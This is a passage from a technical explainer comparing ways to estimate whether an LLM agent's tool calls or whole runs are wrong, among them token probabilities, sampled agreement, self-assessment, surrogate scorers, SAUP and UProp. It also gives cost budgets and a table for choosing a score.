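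- after a successful greedy run: 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.22 = 0.30
- after a failed greedy run: 0.11 × 0.22 + 0.89 × 0.40 = 0.38

Failed runs therefore look more trustworthy than successful ones. If reruns succeed 74% of the time, successful runs score 0.76 and failed runs 0.27, so agreement works as intended. The order reverses when the success rate falls below about 20%. In practice, reruns of an easy task succeed more often than reruns of a hard one, which helps the score. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on 11% of telecom tasks, and for that model the judged outcome still did better than holding back runs at random.

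The same problem can affect agreement on tools. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four attempts. It kept repeating an approach that didn't work, so its tool sequences were about as consistent on those tasks as on tasks that it sometimes solved.

Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database on 1,365 pairs of retail and airline runs. When the judge labeled two runs as agreeing, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 93% of the pairs that did agree. But the check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because two failed runs may or may not have reached the same wrong state. The judge's accuracy is therefore unknown for the kind of pairs that caused the failure on telecom.

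### Asking the model to judge its own run

The model can also evaluate from its own transcript whether the task succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan gave the model the conversation up to its last action, the tool descriptions and the company's policy. They then measured either the probability it assigned to "True" or its stated confidence.

The probability of "True" worked best on BFCL, where its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. It also reached 0.852 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom, the case in which judged agreement fell to 0.342. On airline, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Success rate doesn't explain the spread, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

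The next table summarises the routes. Each value is an average over the 20 combinations of model and task set, using the best AUROC within a group of scores for each combination.

| Group of scores | Scores to choose from | Average of the best | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
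| Agreement on the final message | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking the best score afterwards favours groups with more scores to choose from. Token probabilities had this advantage and still did badly here. The 0.686 for the judged outcome is more impressive than the 0.705 for agreement on actions, because it wasn't picked afterwards from several scores.

It is uncertain whether agreement predicts success better than self-assessment does. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score predicted success better than the best self-assessment score for all five models, by 0.08 to 0.44, but the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

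### Why sampling does better on runs than on single calls

Agreement usually beat token probabilities on whole runs, although G-NLL did at least as well as ten samples on single calls. One reason is that a run contains many chances to diverge. Suppose it has 20 decisions, and at each one the model has a 5% chance of choosing differently. A rerun will then differ from the original at some point 64% of the time, and at least one of three reruns will differ 95% of the time. By contrast, ten samples of a single decision would all agree 60% of the time. A different choice also changes the tool results and user replies that follow, so a small change can lead to a different outcome.

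Token probabilities lose some of their advantage over a long run. As with reasoning before a call, once the assistant has looked up the wrong Maria, it can copy her name into the transfer with high confidence. Any low probability from the lookup is then one value among many, and its effect on the score for the whole run depends on how the developer combines them.

To separate these effects, Bouchard and Chauhan also resampled only the next action. They kept the transcript fixed at each of 647 decisions in GPT-4o-mini's greedy airline runs and had the model write the next action five times without executing it. The best score, average agreement on the action's name, had an AUROC of 0.588. The model chose the same action 92% of the time on average, which left little variation to measure.

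Their suggestion that full reruns add information about how the run unfolds rests on thin evidence. The judged outcome of full reruns scored 0.647 for the same model and tasks, but the interval is wide (0.46 to 0.81) because only 12 of the 50 runs succeeded. The best of the other agreement scores for full reruns was about 0.56, slightly below the next-action score. For this model, the advantage may come from judging outcomes rather than from rerunning the whole task.

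Full reruns also measure more than the agent's uncertainty, because the simulated customer's replies changed with what the agent wrote, even at temperature 0. Reruns would also be impractical with real customers, who would not repeat the same conversation four times.

How the agent called its tools seems to matter less. Bouchard and Chauhan had the agents write actions as ordinary text so that the token probabilities were visible. When GPT-4o-mini instead used the provider's tool-calling interface on retail, the AUROC of the judged outcome was 0.761, versus 0.759 with text.

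All the run-level scores in this comparison describe a finished run, so a bank can use them to choose which completed conversations to review, but not to stop a payment. Rerunning a task is safe only in a simulator or a copy of the real system, because rerunning a real transfer would send the money again.

### Weighting the steps that matter

Other methods try to improve on simple averages by working out how uncertainty at one step affects the rest of the run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight and combine the steps with a root mean square:

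U_run = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)²]

Uᵢ is the mean NLL of the agent's reasoning and action at step i. The weight Wᵢ is larger when the run has drifted from the question or when an action and its result don't fit together. A small language model measures both the drift and the mismatch. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

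Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. With equal weights the run scores 0.36, more than the plain average of 0.27, because squaring emphasises large values. If the third step gets a weight of 2, the run scores 0.70.

The tests covered three sets of questions and three models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all of which could look up information. Averaged over the nine combinations, the AUROC was 0.67 with equal weights and 0.74 with the full method. The full method uses a hidden Markov model, for which people had to label training runs as on or off track. Using the two distances directly as weights reached 0.73 without these labels, so the labelling added little. The gains were largest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the full method did no better than equal weights.

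Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead calculate how much uncertainty a decision inherits from earlier ones. They split the entropy of decision yₜ, given the task x, into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + inherited uncertainty

The inherited part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. Suppose the assistant's lookup returns Lopez 60% of the time and Rossi 40%, and the assistant always pays the person it found. The transfer then has no uncertainty of its own but inherits 0.67 nats from the lookup.

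Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it by sampling. At each step of the run, it samples several decisions and continues with one. The estimate depends on how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the chosen decisions. On command-line tasks and questions that required looking up facts, UProp improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over the best existing methods. Its derivation assumes that the same decisions always produce the same results, which may not hold with a live search engine or a human customer.

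Bouchard and Chauhan did not test UProp, but they adapted several scores from SAUP. They could not replicate SAUP itself because their runs had no separate record of the agent's reasoning and no labels for whether the agent was on track. The best adapted score averaged an AUROC of 0.434 across the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, while the best simple rule, the text probability of the last turn, averaged 0.53.

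The weights made almost no difference, since the version with equal weights averaged 0.426. Low token probabilities at each step did not indicate failure on these tasks, and changing the weights can't fix that. *TRACER* adds other evidence instead. It sets the risk for each step to the largest of four signals: unexpected wording, repetition, a mismatch between an action and its result, and poor coordination with the user. It then scores the run by its riskiest steps, so an agent that confidently repeats a useless call could still receive a high risk score.

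## What each route costs and how to choose

Scoring a tool call can add nothing to the cost of writing it or multiply that cost several times, depending on how much more text a model has to read and write. Scoring also adds delay and software to build and maintain, and it sometimes risks running a tool more than once.

### Model calls, waiting time and engineering

| Route | Extra work for models | Extra wait before the call runs | What the developer needs |
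|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Almost none | An interface that returns the probabilities of the call's tokens, and a parser for each call format |
| Ten samples | Nine more replies | Until the slowest sample arrives | A parser and a rule for matching equivalent calls |
| Stated confidence | One short reply | One short reply | A prompt |
| Surrogate scorer | One pass through a smaller model, or two for PMI | About 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per readout | Hosting for a second model, and labelled calls to set the sign of each readout |
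| Agreement between runs | Three more runs, plus three judge calls if a model compares outcomes | Available only after the run | An environment that the developer can reset |

Every route also needs labelled calls or runs for choosing a threshold.

Ye and colleagues ran eight models on 1,240 requests, using a machine with four A100 GPUs. Generating one greedy reply per request took about 40 minutes in total across the models. Generating ten samples per request took about 3 hours, only 4.5 times as long. They don't explain why it wasn't closer to ten times. One possible reason is that software can often process a prompt once for all ten replies, and GPUs work more efficiently on many replies at once. Another is that the timings may include loading the models. If loading took about three minutes per model, the sampling itself took nearly ten times as long as the greedy decoding.

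At the measured speeds, this machine would take 6.7 hours to generate greedy replies to 100,000 requests and 30 hours to generate ten samples for each. A developer who samples every call would need a second machine. Computing the scores afterwards on a laptop took less than a minute per model and task set, except for the self-check and the entailment comparisons, which need more model calls.

Token probabilities take little storage if the log keeps only a few per position. For a 50-token call, storing each token and five alternatives might take 15 kilobytes, or 1.5 gigabytes a day for 100,000 calls. Storing the probability of every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary would take about 3 terabytes a day.

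Zhao and colleagues timed a 14B-parameter surrogate on one L40S GPU, with about 1,500 tokens of context. The median time was 159 milliseconds for value likelihood and 123 milliseconds for the verdict. They timed only 40 calls, one at a time, so the test doesn't show how long calls would queue at busy times. They did not report timings for the 32B surrogate.

This delay disappears if the surrogate scores the call while the tool is already running. That is fine for a balance lookup, but a transfer has to be scored before it runs. Zhao and colleagues also designed their system to let a call run if the surrogate doesn't return a score in time, but holding the call is safer for a transfer.

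### A budget for 100,000 calls a day

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tool calls a day with Claude Opus 5.5. Each prompt has 4,000 tokens, of which 3,000 are instructions and tool descriptions that never change and 1,000 are conversation. The model writes 250 tokens of reasoning and then a 50-token call, and all 300 are billed as output. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

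Prompt caching reduces the input cost because the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way. For Opus 5.5, writing to the cache costs $5 per million tokens and reading from it costs $0.20. An entry lasts five minutes by default and each use renews it, so a steady flow of more than one call per second keeps the shared 3,000 tokens in the cache.

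The conversation is new each time, so the first sample has to write it to the cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that other requests can use an entry only after the first response begins. If an application requests all ten samples at once, it pays to write the conversation ten times.

The table shows the daily cost. For stated confidence, it assumes another 150 tokens of input and 100 of output.

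| Method | Input | Output | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no caching | $1,600 | $600 | $2,200 |
| One call, with caching | $560 | $600 | $1,160 |
| One call and stated confidence, with caching | $715 | $800 | $1,515 |
| One call, with caching, and a surrogate | $560 | $600 | $1,160 plus GPU rental |
| Ten samples, no caching | $16,000 | $6,000 | $22,000 |
| Ten samples, with caching, all sent at once | $5,600 | $6,000 | $11,600 |
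| Ten samples, with caching, nine sent after the first response begins | $1,280 | $6,000 | $7,280 |

Caching cuts the cost of ten samples by two-thirds and the cost of a single call by nearly half, so ten samples still cost 6.3 times as much as one. Most of the remaining cost is for output, which caching doesn't reduce. The ratio would be about 3.5 if the model wrote no reasoning, and about 9 if it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each call.

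These totals can be converted to OpenAI's current models using the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for input, output and caching, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much. OpenAI keeps cache entries for at least 30 minutes by default, which leaves more time to draw more samples. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can also shorten the wait for the first token of a reply by up to 80%.

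Short prompts may not qualify for caching. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens, while Anthropic's depends on the model. For Opus 4.6 it was 4,096 tokens, slightly more than the whole prompt in this example. For Opus 5 it is 512 tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Changing a tool description invalidates Anthropic's cached prompt, so the descriptions should stay identical across samples.

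The prompt in this example is longer than the one in the surrogate's timing test. If processing time grows in proportion to length, value likelihood would take about 0.43 seconds per call, or 12 hours of GPU time a day. Adding the verdict would raise this to 21 hours, so a single GPU would fall behind at busy times. A surrogate is still much cheaper than sampling, because renting one or two such GPUs costs a small fraction of the $6,120 a day, or $255 an hour, that the nine extra samples cost.

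A developer who doesn't want to host a model could try using a hosted one for the verdict, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. OpenAI lists Luna at $0.05 per million input tokens on a discounted tier where other models cost half their standard rate. If the same discount applies to Luna, its standard rate is $0.10, and 100,000 verdicts a day would cost about $41 at that rate. Zhao and colleagues did not name Luna among their surrogates, so a developer would need to test it first.

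### Side effects of rerunning a task

Sampling the next call without executing it is normally safe, but rerunning a whole task executes every call again. If a task includes sending 40 euros, the original run and three reruns together send 160 euros.

The runs can also interfere with each other. The first transfer lowers the balance, so on a later run the agent may find too little money in the account and do something else. The runs would then disagree for a reason unrelated to the model's uncertainty. An environment that resets to the same starting state before every run avoids both problems.

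Even tools that only read data can be expensive to rerun. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. If a task includes five searches, three reruns add $0.15 in search fees. By comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan paid about $0.002 per task for the judge that compared the runs.

Sampling the next call can also have side effects if the provider runs the tool itself, as with Anthropic's web search. Ten samples may then trigger ten or more searches. Turning off web search for the samples prevents this, but it changes the prompt the model sees and stops the samples from reusing the cached instructions and conversation.

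Suppose the 100,000 calls in the budget belong to 10,000 runs of ten calls each. At the cached price, three reruns of every task would cost $3,480 a day, plus $20 for the judge. That is less than the $6,120 for nine more samples of every call, because each call is repeated only three times. The environment will probably cost more than the reruns, because the developer has to build a safe copy of every tool, restore the data as it was when the task began, and simulate the customer's replies.

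Bouchard and Chauhan recommend sampled runs mainly when a developer already repeats runs for evaluation, or when the stakes justify the cost. A bank that tests each new version of its assistant in a simulator could measure agreement across those runs at little extra cost.

### Sampling only the doubtful calls

A developer can reduce the cost of sampling by computing a cheap score for every call and drawing more samples only when the score suggests the call may be wrong. In the budget above, drawing nine more samples for 10% of the calls would cost about $610 a day, compared with $6,120 for all of them. The first call writes the prompt to the cache, so the extra samples can read it from there if they follow within five minutes.

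Sampling can also stop at the first disagreement. If each new sample has a 30% chance of differing from the proposed call, the application draws an average of 3.2 samples, out of a maximum of nine. With a 5% chance it draws 7.4, and if the model always repeats the call, it draws all nine. Stopping early therefore saves the most samples on uncertain calls and none on calls the model always repeats, which is another reason to screen calls first with a score that takes little compute.

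The evidence for this two-stage approach is indirect. Mao and colleagues saved tokens by resampling only at uncertain steps, but they did not measure how well this detected wrong calls. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a surrogate can direct limited checking by planting one error in each sequence of calls and allowing one check per sequence. Checking the lowest-confidence call led to a repair in 92% of xLAM sequences and 65% of NESTFUL sequences, compared with 42% and 40% for a randomly chosen call. The benefit would probably be smaller for natural errors.

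Two-stage sampling can't catch a wrong call whose first-stage score looks safe, because the application never draws more samples of it. The threshold for the second stage also needs its own labelled calls, taken from those flagged as doubtful in the first stage. Wrong calls are more common in that group, so a call with unanimous samples is more likely to be wrong there than among calls in general.

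Another way to decide which calls to check is by how much harm a mistake could do. Zhao and colleagues suggest scoring only calls that write data, issue refunds or delete something, although they did not measure the savings. A bank could combine the two rules by sampling every large transfer, and smaller ones only when G-NLL is high.

### Choosing a score

Testing a route costs little compared with using it on every call. Sampling 1,000 requests ten times each without caching would cost $220 with Opus 5.5, or $110 through Anthropic's batch service, which charges half price for replies that can wait. Labelling the calls may well cost more than generating them. If the agent gets 10% of the requests wrong, the test will include about 100 errors, and the AUROC will have a standard error of about 0.03. A test of this size can reject a score close to guessing, but it can't separate two scores that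 differ by 0.02.

Scores for whole runs need a separate check on late steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that on HotpotQA, a single recalibration across all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. An application that relied on the overall figure would still trust many runs that were about to fail.

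In the table below, "varied" means repeated samples of the same request often produce different calls. "High harm" means a wrong call does several times as much damage as a correct call does good.

| Probabilities for the call | Repeated samples | What to score | Harm of an error | Try first | Check that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Either | Single call | Low or moderate | G-NLL | Token count alone ranks labelled calls about as well |
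| Available | Varied | Single call | High | G-NLL, then samples of the doubtful calls | Too many of the labelled calls that pass are wrong |
| Available | Nearly identical | Single call | High | G-NLL, with a surrogate as a second check | The surrogate finds few errors that G-NLL misses |
| Hidden | Varied | Single call | Low or moderate | Self-consistency with AST matching | Calls with unanimous samples are wrong almost as often as the rest |
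| Hidden | Nearly identical | Single call | Low or moderate | Stated confidence | Right and wrong calls get similar ratings |
| Hidden | Either | Single call | High | A surrogate's combined score | It ranks labelled calls no better than stated confidence |
| Either | Either | Single call | Severe and irreversible | Confirmation by a person for every call, with any of the scores above to highlight doubtful ones | People approve wrong calls planted as a test |
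| Either | Varied | Finished run, with a resettable environment | Any | Agreement on the judged outcome | The number of turns predicts success as well, or most runs fail |
| Either | Either | Finished run, without a resettable environment | Any | The model's judgement of its own run | The number of turns predicts success as well, or confidence stays high in long runs that fail |
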